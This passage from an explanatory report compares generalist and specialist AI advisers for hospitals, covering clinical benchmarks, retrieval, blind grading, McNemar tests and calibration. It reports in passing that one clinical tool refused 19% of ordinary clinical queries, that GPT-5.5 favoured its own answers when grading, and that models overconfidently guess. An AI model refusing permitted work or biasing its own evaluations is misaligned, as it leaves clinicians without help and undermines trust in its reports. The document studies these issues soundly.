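The website also had two advantages that someone asking for advice may not have. It posted problems that the insiders had failed to solve, which left out the ones they could solve easily. The companies could also check each submission against clear criteria and reject the bad ones, and only 59 of the 993 people who submitted solutions won anything. A hospital that asks one outsider how to merge two wards, and then follows the advice, has no similar way to screen out bad advice.

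Forecasting provides a different kind of evidence because outsiders and specialists answer the same questions. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported on 284 experts who had made predictions about politics and economics over many years. Specialists in a region were no more accurate than experts in other subjects who followed the region in the news. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did clearly worse than both. Knowledge therefore helped, but only up to about the level of a well-read non-specialist. Experience teaches little about long-range politics, so we should not expect the same result in a field such as neonatal infections.

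AI models are very well-read non-specialists, and researchers have compared them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing comparison, ForecastBench, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores 0.09. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4.5, so the gap may already have closed.

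### Epistemic trespassing

In "Epistemic Trespassing" (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes experts in one field who pass judgment on questions in another, where they lack the relevant evidence or the skill to interpret it. He argues that they should usually be much less confident than they are. Success in their own field may make it harder for them to doubt themselves, because they are used to being right and may not know enough about the new field to notice their mistakes.

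Linus Pauling is a standard example. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954, and in 1970 he published a book recommending large doses of vitamin C against the common cold. He and the surgeon Ewan Cameron later reported that cancer patients who took vitamin C lived much longer than others. But they had compared their patients with past patients from hospital records rather than assigning treatment at random. Two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic then found no benefit. Pauling objected to how the clinic ran the trials and kept recommending vitamin C for the rest of his life. He was not completely wrong about colds, since a 2013 review of trials by Harri Hemilä and Elizabeth Chalker found that taking vitamin C regularly shortens them by about 8% in adults, though it does not prevent them in most people.

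Pauling understood the chemistry of vitamin C better than most doctors. But he seems to have lacked a clinical researcher's distrust of comparisons with past patients, who may have been sicker to begin with. Chemists rarely need that distrust, because samples of a compound do not differ the way groups of patients do.

Defenders of crossing fields can reply that many questions do not belong to a single field. Ballantyne accepts this and calls such questions "hybridized". Whether to merge two wards is partly a question about medicine, partly about staffing and partly about money, so anyone who answers it must go outside their own field. Defenders can also reply that science would lose a lot if researchers never left their own fields. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Many palaeontologists resisted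 the idea, but researchers later identified a huge crater of the right age in Mexico.

Alvarez worked differently from Pauling. He worked with a geologist from the start, and the team's main evidence was a layer of the metal iridium, which other scientists could look for in rocks elsewhere. A hospital can take both precautions by pairing the model with someone from the field and preferring advice that its staff can test.

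### Can thinking replace experiment?

Some writers argue that no amount of ability could replace experience, because thinking alone cannot find some answers. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this argument in his 2008 essay "Thinkism", his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his example, even a superhuman AI could not work out how to stop ageing by reading all the existing medical research, because the research does not contain the answer. Someone would still have to run experiments and wait for cells and patients to respond, and although simulations help, they need testing too.

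Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts part of this argument in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He suggests asking of each task how much extra intelligence would help and what else limits progress. Those limits include the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Unlike Kelly, he emphasizes that intelligence can find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by designing faster experiments. He therefore expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

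Amodei's list works well on the hospital's questions. For question A, choosing a drug for an unusual combination of conditions, research exists on each condition and the hard part is putting it together, so a more intelligent adviser should give better answers. For question B, predicting readmissions, the adviser lacks data that the hospital has in its records. For question C, the ward merger, almost every factor on the list except physics limits the adviser, and a much more intelligent model would still lack information about how the night staff will react.

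The evidence from 2026 is mostly consistent with this. AI has made great progress in mathematics, but Kelly's argument never applied there, because nobody has to wait for an experiment and a computer can check a proof. Progress has been slower in work inside organisations, where models fell short on the workplace tasks that Hong tested and on the evaluations that METR asked them to design. Missing context may explain part of this, but so may a lack of skill, and these results cannot separate the two.

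Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a narrower claim in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because the main limit is how predictable the events are. If models have now caught up with superforecasters, that would fit this view, but a large and lasting lead would count against it. Nobody knows how much better than 0.081 a perfect forecaster could do on those questions, so it is hard to say in advance how large a lead is possible.

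The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks human employees are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they work. In a 2025 essay on why he expected AI to take longer than many people in the industry did, he compares the way people use language models to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student tries once and leaves, and the teacher leaves notes for the next one on what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes.

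The San Francisco hospital fits Patel's description, because the staff did the learning and passed it on to Claude by repeatedly rewriting their instructions. But this worked better than Patel's analogy suggests, perhaps because much of what the model lacked was easy to put into words, such as which problems the hospital could not fix. Unlike training a human apprentice, writing instructions also lets the hospital prepare any number of copies of the model at once. Patel's argument is stronger for skills that are hard to write down. A developer can still train a system for the setting where those skills are needed, as the expert-level results in video consultations show, but then the hospital is no longer relying on general ability alone.

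### What carries over from people to models

The human studies probably underestimate a generalist model on questions of explicit knowledge. The able novices in the soccer study knew little because they had not followed soccer. A model has read more about soccer, cardiology and contract law than any human novice, and more than most specialists. On question A, it resembles the high-IQ experts in Schneider and Bjorklund's study at least as much as it does the high-IQ novices.

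The figures for ability do not apply directly to an AI adviser either. A validity of 0.31 describes differences between human employees, most of whom are within a fairly narrow range of ability, so we cannot use it to predict how an adviser far outside that range would perform. Ability might matter much more at that level, or the shortage of local facts might cancel most of the benefit.

An AI adviser still needs the facts, as a human one does. It can't work out from intelligence alone which nurse is on leave, or what happened to last year's patients if nobody recorded it. In people, ability helps most with the parts of a task that depend on reasoning, such as noticing that a fast player has become slow. A model is likely to help in the same way, by finding contradictions in a plan or consequences that the staff overlooked, even when it knows little about the wards.

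The success of outsiders carries over only partly to an AI model. On InnoCentive, an average of about 240 people with different training examined each problem. Asking one model 240 times produces much less variety, since all the answers come from the same training. The physicist solved the chemists' problem by connecting two fields, and a model may still do this with fields that no single person knows. A company with a clear way to test solutions loses little by asking a model.

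We can also guess a lot about what a person can do from what they have already done. A doctor who can explain a rare drug interaction has almost certainly treated patients, so her explanation is also good evidence of experience. A model can give the same explanation without ever having learned how a patient fared on its advice. Its knowledge, though real, is therefore not a sign of the other grounding, such as experience with patients, that a person with the same knowledge would usually have.

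## Test the generalist against the specialist on your own cases

Published comparisons disagree, so a hospital can't simply rely on one instead of running its own test. Two of them come from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, and have the same senior author, Eric Oermann. In one, generalist models gave better answers to doctors' questions than two AI tools made for doctors. In the other, a small model trained on the hospital's own records made better predictions than generalist models hundreds of times its size.

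### Answering doctors' questions

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Both tools draw only from clinical sources, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. The final version, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, compares them with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in three stages:

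- **Exam questions.** The systems answered 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, from a public set called MedQA.
- **HealthBench.** They responded to 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's public set of realistic health conversations. A panel of three AI models graded the responses by majority vote.
- **Real queries.** They answered 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US doctors graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, with three doctors grading each answer. They gave scores from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

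The generalist models did better at every stage. For the real queries, the researchers also included Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results.

| System | Average score on real queries | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
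| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

All 12 doctors ranked the generalist models above the clinical tools overall, but they often disagreed about individual answers. Their agreement was only 0.10 to 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were small, with two doctors' scores for the same answer falling within a point of each other about nine times in ten. The ranking can be reliable even though a single grade is not, because much of this noise averages out over 1,800 gradings. A hospital that asks one doctor to grade ten answers can't rely on that averaging.

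The doctors could also flag an answer as harmful or as containing invented facts, and the six systems did not differ significantly on either. This is only mildly reassuring, because 100 queries are too few to compare rare errors. A system that gives no harmful answers in 100 tries could still give them about 3% of the time.

OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity (2.84), and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The doctors' written comments on low-scoring answers only partly support this. Thirteen comments described an OpenEvidence answer as disorganised, but 12 said an OpenEvidence answer left out information critical to safety, compared with two to four such comments for each generalist model. Comments were optional, so these counts are rough.

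### What the reviewers and vendors objected to

The original study did not include the real queries. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model had graded the answers, and another OpenAI model was among the top performers. The researchers replaced the single grader with a panel of the same three generalist models being tested. The reviewer still found this circular, and the researchers agreed to treat the doctors' grades as the main evidence.

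A model may also have seen the questions and answers from both public benchmarks during training, a problem called contamination. The researchers could not rule this out, but they said the 100 real queries had never been public and produced the same gap between the generalist models and the clinical tools.

The reviewer also thought the comparison was unequal because the researchers typed questions into the clinical tools through a web browser but sent them to the generalist models through a programming interface. A website may add hidden instructions or cut answers short. The researchers replied that the clinical tools had no public programming interface. They also declined to match the length and format of the answers, because these are part of what a doctor gets from each product. That reasoning makes sense for a hospital choosing a product, but the comparison doesn't show which system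 has the better medical knowledge.

The timing also differed on the public benchmarks, where the researchers compared generalist models from February 2026 with answers they had collected from the clinical tools in late 2025. For the real queries, they questioned all the systems in February.

Spichak (2026) reports the vendors' responses in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. UpToDate criticised the "limited, non-reproducible sample". The researchers had released their grading rubric and some sample questions, but not all 100 queries. Releasing them all would have let others check the result, but future models could then have trained on them. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the study appeared after OpenEvidence declined. Oermann stands by the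 study and says the team disclosed its relevant interests.

### The opposite result from a different set of questions

Later in June 2026, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar comparison, which OpenEvidence won. It used 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence. For each question, one of 149 doctors, chosen from the relevant specialty, saw answers from two unnamed systems and said which was better. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won more often than it lost, by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21 points.

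The researchers do not work for OpenEvidence, but the company collected the data and ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence won by a smaller margin among those who didn't.

The source of the questions may explain much of the conflict. Generalist models won on the NYU questions, which came from people using GPT, while OpenEvidence won on Feng and colleagues' questions, which came from its own users. Doctors may take different problems to each tool. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a research centre and worked on neither study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, each set of questions favours the tool it came from. This can't be the whole explanation,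 because OpenEvidence also won on questions from HealthBench, leading by 14 points on accuracy.

Both studies are already partly out of date. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that Darwin, a new OpenEvidence model, scored 100% on MedQA in September. Once a system can get every question right, an exam is not much use for choosing between the best systems.

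### Predicting what will happen to patients

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on five tasks using notes from NYU Langone. Four were to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days, whether the patient would die in hospital, how long the stay would last, and whether the insurer would reject the claim. The fifth was to estimate from an admission note how much chronic illness the patient had.

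The researchers scored the models by AUROC, which for readmission is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to one who did not. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. Without training on the tasks, models did well only at predicting deaths, where the best scored 94.2%. On the other four tasks, scores ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%.

The team then built its own model, Lang1, in two steps. In the first step, pretraining, Lang1 learned to predict the next word in web pages and the hospital's notes. Its reading comprehension improved with more training, but its scores on the hospital tasks stayed near or below chance. In the second step, fine-tuning, the researchers trained it on notes paired with the actual outcomes. For readmission, they used up to 362,259 discharge notes, each labelled with whether the patient had returned.

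After fine-tuning, a version of Lang1 with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat the best untuned model on all five tasks. Its lead ranged from 1.7 points for deaths to 23.7 points for rejected insurance claims. One of the models it beat, DeepSeek R1, is 671 times as large. On readmissions in 2024, Lang1 scored 76.5%, which is useful but far from perfect.

Pretraining on the hospital's notes still helped. When the researchers skipped this step and only fine-tuned a model for readmission, it scored seven points lower. They also fine-tuned two generalist models on the same tasks, and Lang1 beat them by 3.6 to 6.8 points. One of the two had 70 billion parameters, and the researchers had only enough memory to adjust a small part of it, so full fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap.

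The generalist models in this study, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek R1, are much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models may do better, but extra reasoning does not always help with this kind of task. *ReMedi* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted readmissions correctly 63% of the time when it answered directly, but only 50% of the time when it reasoned step by step. Its accuracy was lower with reasoning because it predicted a return for nearly everyone, including 97% of the patients who did not come back. A current model with access to the hospital's records might do better by writing a program that fits a statistical formula to them.

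### Why both NYU results can be right

The clinical tools and Lang1 are both specialist models, but they are grounded in different kinds of medical information. OpenEvidence and UpToDate supply published medical knowledge. A generalist model has read much of the same material, and the researchers in both comparisons let the generalists search the web, so the clinical tools had little information that the generalists lacked. Lang1 had learned from hundreds of thousands of outcomes that had never been on the web. The hospital's question A, about drugs for an unusual patient, resembles the questions in the first NYU study. Its question B, about readmissions, is one of the tasks in the second study.

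Before paying for a specialist model, a hospital should ask the vendor what the model offers that a generalist model with web search does not. The tumour-board results showed that a medical label is not enough. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, too, most medical models did no better than several general ones. According to the study, this does not prove medical training useless, because the models also differed in age, scale and overall capability. Medical training seems to help more with images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a fairly small medical model, did better on medical images than much larger general models. In one comparison, a version of MedGemma cost 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive rival.

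A model trained at another hospital may not work as well locally. When NYU Langone tried NYUTron, Lang1's predecessor, at its Manhattan and Brooklyn hospitals, accuracy differed between the two because their patients were different. Oermann says in NYU Langone's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System* that fine-tuning on local data made up for the drop. Lang1 transferred better, and for predicting readmissions at a Boston hospital, training it on NYU's notes worked almost as well as training it on the Boston hospital's own. A large hospital system can afford to build such a model, since pretraining the one-billion-parameter version cost about $180,000 in computing. A small hospital would probably do better to fit a simple formula to its own records.

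### Law and finance

Legal research resembles question A, since the answers are mostly in print. Vals AI tested ChatGPT, three legal AI tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and practising lawyers on the same 200 questions, which leading US law firms had helped to develop (Scott, 2025, *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*). The four AI systems scored within four points of each other, and all did better than the lawyers (LawNext, 2025, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*).

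The legal tools had a clearer advantage in supporting their answers with valid legal sources, beating ChatGPT by six points. Mondaq's *README Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* considers this difference material because lawyers have to verify what an AI tells them. The AI systems had trouble with questions that covered several jurisdictions or asked for specific citations, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. The results may also overstate or understate the performance of legal tools as a group, because Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that key companies did not take part and that at least one participant did not want its results made public.

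The best-known comparison in finance dates from 2023. Early that year Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model trained about half on financial documents and half on general text, and Xianzhi Li and colleagues later compared its published scores with GPT-4's. On a series of linked questions about the figures in company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations in financial agreements, but a much simpler program trained on labelled examples of that task beat both. These models are long out of date, but the pattern is similar to the one in medicine. The generalist did better when the task required reasoning about a document, and training on labelled examples of the task helped more than training on a lot of financial text.

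### When retrieved documents help and when they mislead

Many specialist tools use retrieval, which means they search a collection of documents and give the most relevant passages to a language model before it answers. This is most useful when the answer is obscure, recent or local. In a 2023 study, Alex Mallen and colleagues tested language models on about 14,000 questions on subjects that ranged from famous to obscure. Retrieval helped a lot with the obscure subjects. With famous ones, the models often answered correctly without it, and a misleading passage sometimes led them to a wrong answer.

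A model may also rely too much on a document. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou tested this in 2024 by giving six leading models documents with altered facts, such as wrong drug doses. The models replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They did this less often when the altered figure was further from the truth, so a slightly wrong dose may do more damage than an absurd one.

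Relevant passages that don't contain the answer can also lead to errors. Hailey Joren and colleagues at Google found that Gemma, a small model, answered 10% of questions wrongly when it had no documents, but 66% when it had documents with too little information to answer the question. The extra text seems to have made the model less likely to respond "I don't know". Today's leading models are probably better at this, but a hospital can check by adding a few test cases where the documents are out of date or leave out the answer.

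Even a real citation may not support the claim it accompanies. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not test whether they supported the claims. Researchers at Stanford did test this in law in 2024, and found that leading legal research tools with retrieval gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. A lawyer using the tools with retrieval would still have had to open the sources.

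### Choose cases that the models have not seen

A hospital can avoid many of the problems in the published studies by using its own past cases. For each type of question, staff draw cases at random from recent records instead of picking memorable ones. They should not take all the cases from queries already sent to one of the tools, because that may be what went wrong in the two medical comparisons. To avoid this, staff can write down every question of that type for a few weeks, whether they would normally ask an AI, a colleague or nobody.

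The cases should be more recent than the models' training data and should never have appeared in public. Staff also have to remove everything written after the decision, because a mention of a "second admission", for example, would reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict. Any system that receives patient records must have the hospital's approval to handle them. A human specialist should be someone who did not treat these patients and does not remember them.

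The three hospital questions need different kinds of test:

- **Question A (which drug).** A patient who did well on one drug might have done even better on the other, so the outcome alone doesn't reveal the right choice. Two experienced doctors can write down which answers they would accept before they see what either adviser recommends.
- **Question B (who will return).** The records supply the right answers, so nobody has to grade anything. But only about 11% of patients in the NYU data returned within 30 days, so a sample of 100 would contain about 11 returns. The hospital should use thousands of past patients.
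- **Question C (merging the wards).** The hospital can test only parts of this question, such as whether the adviser spots known problems in old staffing plans.

### Grade the answers blind

Someone who will not be grading removes the systems' names, puts the answers in the same plain format and shuffles their order. At least two specialists in the field then grade each answer separately, and a third settles any disagreement. Everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as right, how to score a refusal, and what makes an error dangerous. It is better to ask graders whether an answer would have led to an acceptable decision than to ask how good it is, because the NYU doctors agreed more often on whether an answer was acceptable than on its exact score.

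Graders tend to prefer longer answers. In Feng and colleagues' study, every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one 83% of the time. Giving graders a list of the facts an acceptable answer must contain helps them ignore length.

A hospital that wants to save time by having an AI model grade the answers should first compare the model's grades with those of its own doctors on a sample of the cases. Feng and colleagues gave three generalist models the same comparisons as the doctors. The models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its overall rankings tended to run slightly opposite to the doctors'. Combining the three models did not solve the problem.

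### Count the cases where only one adviser was right

Suppose the hospital gives 100 cases for question A to a generalist model and a specialist, with these results:

| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalist right** | 68 | 15 |
| **Generalist wrong** | 6 | 11 |

The generalist was right on 83 cases and the specialist on 74. In 79 cases, both were right or both were wrong, so those cases don't help to choose between them. The evidence comes from the other 21 cases, of which the generalist got 15 right and the specialist 6.

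The exact McNemar test estimates how easily luck could produce such a split. If the two advisers were equally good, each of the 21 cases would be like tossing a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(21,0) + C(21,1) + … + C(21,6)] / 2²¹ = 2 × 82,160 / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.08

where C(21,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 21. Equally good advisers would therefore produce a result like this about 8% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5% before they call a difference established, so the nine-point lead is not yet conclusive. It is also fragile. If the graders had decided that the generalist was right after all on one of the specialist's six wins, the split would be 15 to 5 and p would be about 0.04.

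The results fit anything from no real difference to a generalist lead of about 18 points. A p-value of 0.08 does not mean that the advisers are equally good, or that there is an 8% chance that they are. If both advisers cost the same and mistakes are easy to undo, the hospital might reasonably use the generalist while it collects more cases. If using the generalist would mean replacing a specialist whom its doctors trust, the hospital should wait.

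The best remedy is a larger test. If the generalist really is nine points better and the advisers split the cases as they did here, a test of 100 cases will detect the difference only about half the time. About 200 cases would raise the chance to roughly 80%. If the proportions stayed the same in that larger test, the split would be 30 to 12 and p would be about 0.008. To detect a lead of only four or five points, the hospital would need about 800 cases. It should choose the number in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases until p drops below 0.05 will too often find a difference that isn't there.

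The hospital should count dangerous errors separately. A generalist that wins 15 to 6 may still be the worse choice if two of its mistakes could have killed a patient and none of the specialist's could have. If the advisers state how confident they are, staff should record this for every case so they can check whether the advisers are right more often when they are more confident.

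## Check whether the adviser's confidence means anything in this field

After testing the adviser on its own cases, the hospital has a list of graded answers and the adviser's stated confidence in each. If high confidence goes with right answers, staff can act on the confident answers and send the doubtful ones to a specialist. But they have to check this for each type of question, because an adviser whose confidence is reliable on textbook medicine may be just as confident, and much less accurate, about the hospital's own wards.

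### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an adviser's confidence figures match how often it is right. Discrimination is how well those figures separate right answers from wrong ones. An adviser can have either without the other. If it gives every patient the average chance of returning, it is well calibrated but has no discrimination. If it is right half the time, and gives 95% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one, its discrimination is perfect, because staff could keep only the answers at 95%, but its calibration is terrible.

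The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of ten percentage points each, and find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total number of answers, a is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and c is the bin's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated adviser has an ECE of zero.

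The Brier score, which ForecastBench uses for forecasters, needs no bins:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the confidence in one answer, and y is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Better calibration and better discrimination both lower the score. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, but that is a poor baseline for rare events. About 11% of the NYU patients returned within 30 days, so an adviser that gave every patient an 11% chance would score 0.098 without knowing anything about individual patients. On question B, about readmissions, the hospital should compare its advisers' scores with 0.098.

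The NYU researchers used AUROC to score predictions of readmission. It measures only discrimination, which here means how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 50% is again no better than guessing.

### Why one overall figure can mislead

Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions and states 90% confidence in each answer. Half the questions are about textbook medicine and half are about local matters, such as how long the hospital's laboratory takes to return results.

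| Questions | Right answers | Confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 textbook | 45 (90%) | 90% | 0 points | 0.09 |
| 50 local | 30 (60%) | 90% | 30 points | 0.33 |
| All 100 | 75 (75%) | 90% | 15 points | 0.21 |

Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score for the local questions is (30 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81) / 50 = 0.33.

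The overall gap of 15 points is wrong for both types of question. A manager who saw only the bottom row might subtract 15 points from the adviser's confidence in every answer. She would then trust the textbook answers too little and the local answers still too much.

The overall gap also depends on the mix of questions. If the test had contained 90 textbook questions and 10 local ones, with the same accuracy on each type, the gap would have been only 3 points and the adviser would have looked almost perfectly calibrated. Published calibration figures mostly come from exam questions, so they have the same weakness.

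### Does training in the field help?

A hospital might expect a medical model's confidence to match its accuracy on medical questions better than a general model's does. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested this with ten open models and 1,810 exam-style questions from 11 clinical specialties. It measured confidence mainly by asking each question ten times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and checking how much the answers varied.

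Biomedical training helped accuracy in small models but not in large ones. With about 8 billion parameters, the biomedical model tended to be more accurate than the general one. With 70 billion, the general model, Llama 3.1, was more accurate than the biomedical model in 7 of the 11 specialties. In paediatrics, for example, Llama 3.1 got 85% right and the biomedical model got 78%.

The most accurate model was not always the best calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 89% right, but Llama 3.1 was better calibrated. The smallest model got only about half the obstetrics questions right, yet its confidence was the best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On questions about procedures and operations, the large biomedical model was the most accurate, with 72% right, but its confidence was the worst calibrated and the worst at separating right answers from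 wrong ones. If the hospital had chosen that model for its accuracy and then used its confidence to decide which answers to double-check, it would have checked many correct answers and missed incorrect ones.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared one general model with one specialised model, each with 8 billion parameters. The models had to choose the correct definition of a medical term from a patient's notes, and to decide whether a word in the notes was jargon. The general model did slightly better on definitions (76% against 74%, which could be chance) and clearly better at spotting jargon (59% against 53%, where guessing scores 50%).

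The medical model was also overconfident. On the jargon-spotting task, it got 368 questions wrong that the general model got right, and in 367 of those it labelled an ordinary word as jargon. Its training seems to have biased it toward finding technical language in clinical notes.

This small medical model did worse than its general counterpart, whereas Testoni and Calixto's tended to do better. The two models had different medical training and faced different tasks, so the results don't conflict. Both studies found signs that medical training makes models overconfident. The models in both studies are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the exact figures matter less than the variation between specialties and types of question.

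Training can also improve calibration if developers design it to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese-Jev*, trained a small model to assign probabilities to a list of possible answers, and rewarded it for matching the right probabilities as well as choosing the right answer. On general tasks in Chinese, the model's expected calibration error was 3.8%, compared with 11.5% for Jev, a commercial model with nearly the same accuracy. A hospital could ask a vendor whether the model was trained to give accurate probabilities or only correct answers.

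### Why ranking can hold up when calibration does not

One study seems to point the other way. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, gave five models three sets of questions that became steadily more specialised. They had the models judge their own answers in several ways, and report that the quality of the confidence stayed roughly stable even as accuracy fell. These are the results of the best method for the most accurate model and for a much smaller one:

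| | Common misconceptions | Academic subjects | Medical entrance exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: accuracy | 74% | 64% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1: AUROC | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Ministral 3 3B: accuracy | 40% | 36% | 22% |
| Ministral 3 3B: AUROC | 62% | 72% | 74% |

Kapikiran and colleagues call their measure "Calibration-AUC", but it is an AUROC, so it measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the confidence figures. If a model added 20 points to every figure, its AUROC would stay the same while its calibration got much worse. A model can therefore rank its answers about as well on more specialised questions even if its accuracy falls and its confidence does not.

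An older study, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested five models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, on newly generated reasoning problems. Each model was more accurate on the questions where it was more confident. But the models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points, and average confidence was similar for strong and weak models. People recruited online were much closer, estimating 70% when they got 66% of the questions right. The models were also most overconfident where they sounded less sure. When the confidence of GPT-4o or o1 dropped by 10 points, accuracy dropped by about 25 points.

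This does not explain everything, because Testoni and Calixto found that discrimination also got worse on harder types of question. They used different models and measured confidence differently, and either could be responsible. To settle this, someone would have to give the same models questions at several levels of specialisation, measure confidence the same way throughout, and report both ECE and AUROC. They should also include local questions, since even a medical entrance exam tests published knowledge.

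Hospital staff can correct bad calibration by replacing the adviser's stated confidence figures with more accurate ones. But if the adviser is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, adjusting the figures won't help staff tell them apart.

### Why models guess

Models often answer confidently when they should suspend judgment (AI researchers call this abstaining). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this overconfidence to both stages of training.

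In pretraining, a model learns to produce text like the text it has read. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday doesn't. If the date hardly ever appears in the text, the model cannot tell it from the 364 other plausible dates. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements as true or false, when half of them are true. They also show that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, we should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Many local facts, such as who covers the night shift on Ward 6, are like birthdays in that a model can't infer them from a textbook.

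Later training could teach the model to admit that it does not know, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. A developer who wants a high score will therefore end up with a model that guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people whose preferences shape a model's training also often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

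Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to tell the model how sure it should be before answering, and to penalise wrong answers to match. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. The adviser in the earlier example would break even on the textbook questions (45 − 5 × 9 = 0) and lose 150 points on the local ones (30 − 20 × 9). Under ordinary scoring, the same guesses about local matters would have earned it 30 points.

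Some tests now give models credit for declining to guess, though usually not much. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, includes a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience in its main index. Accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding wrong guesses counts for 5%.

### How often current models abstain

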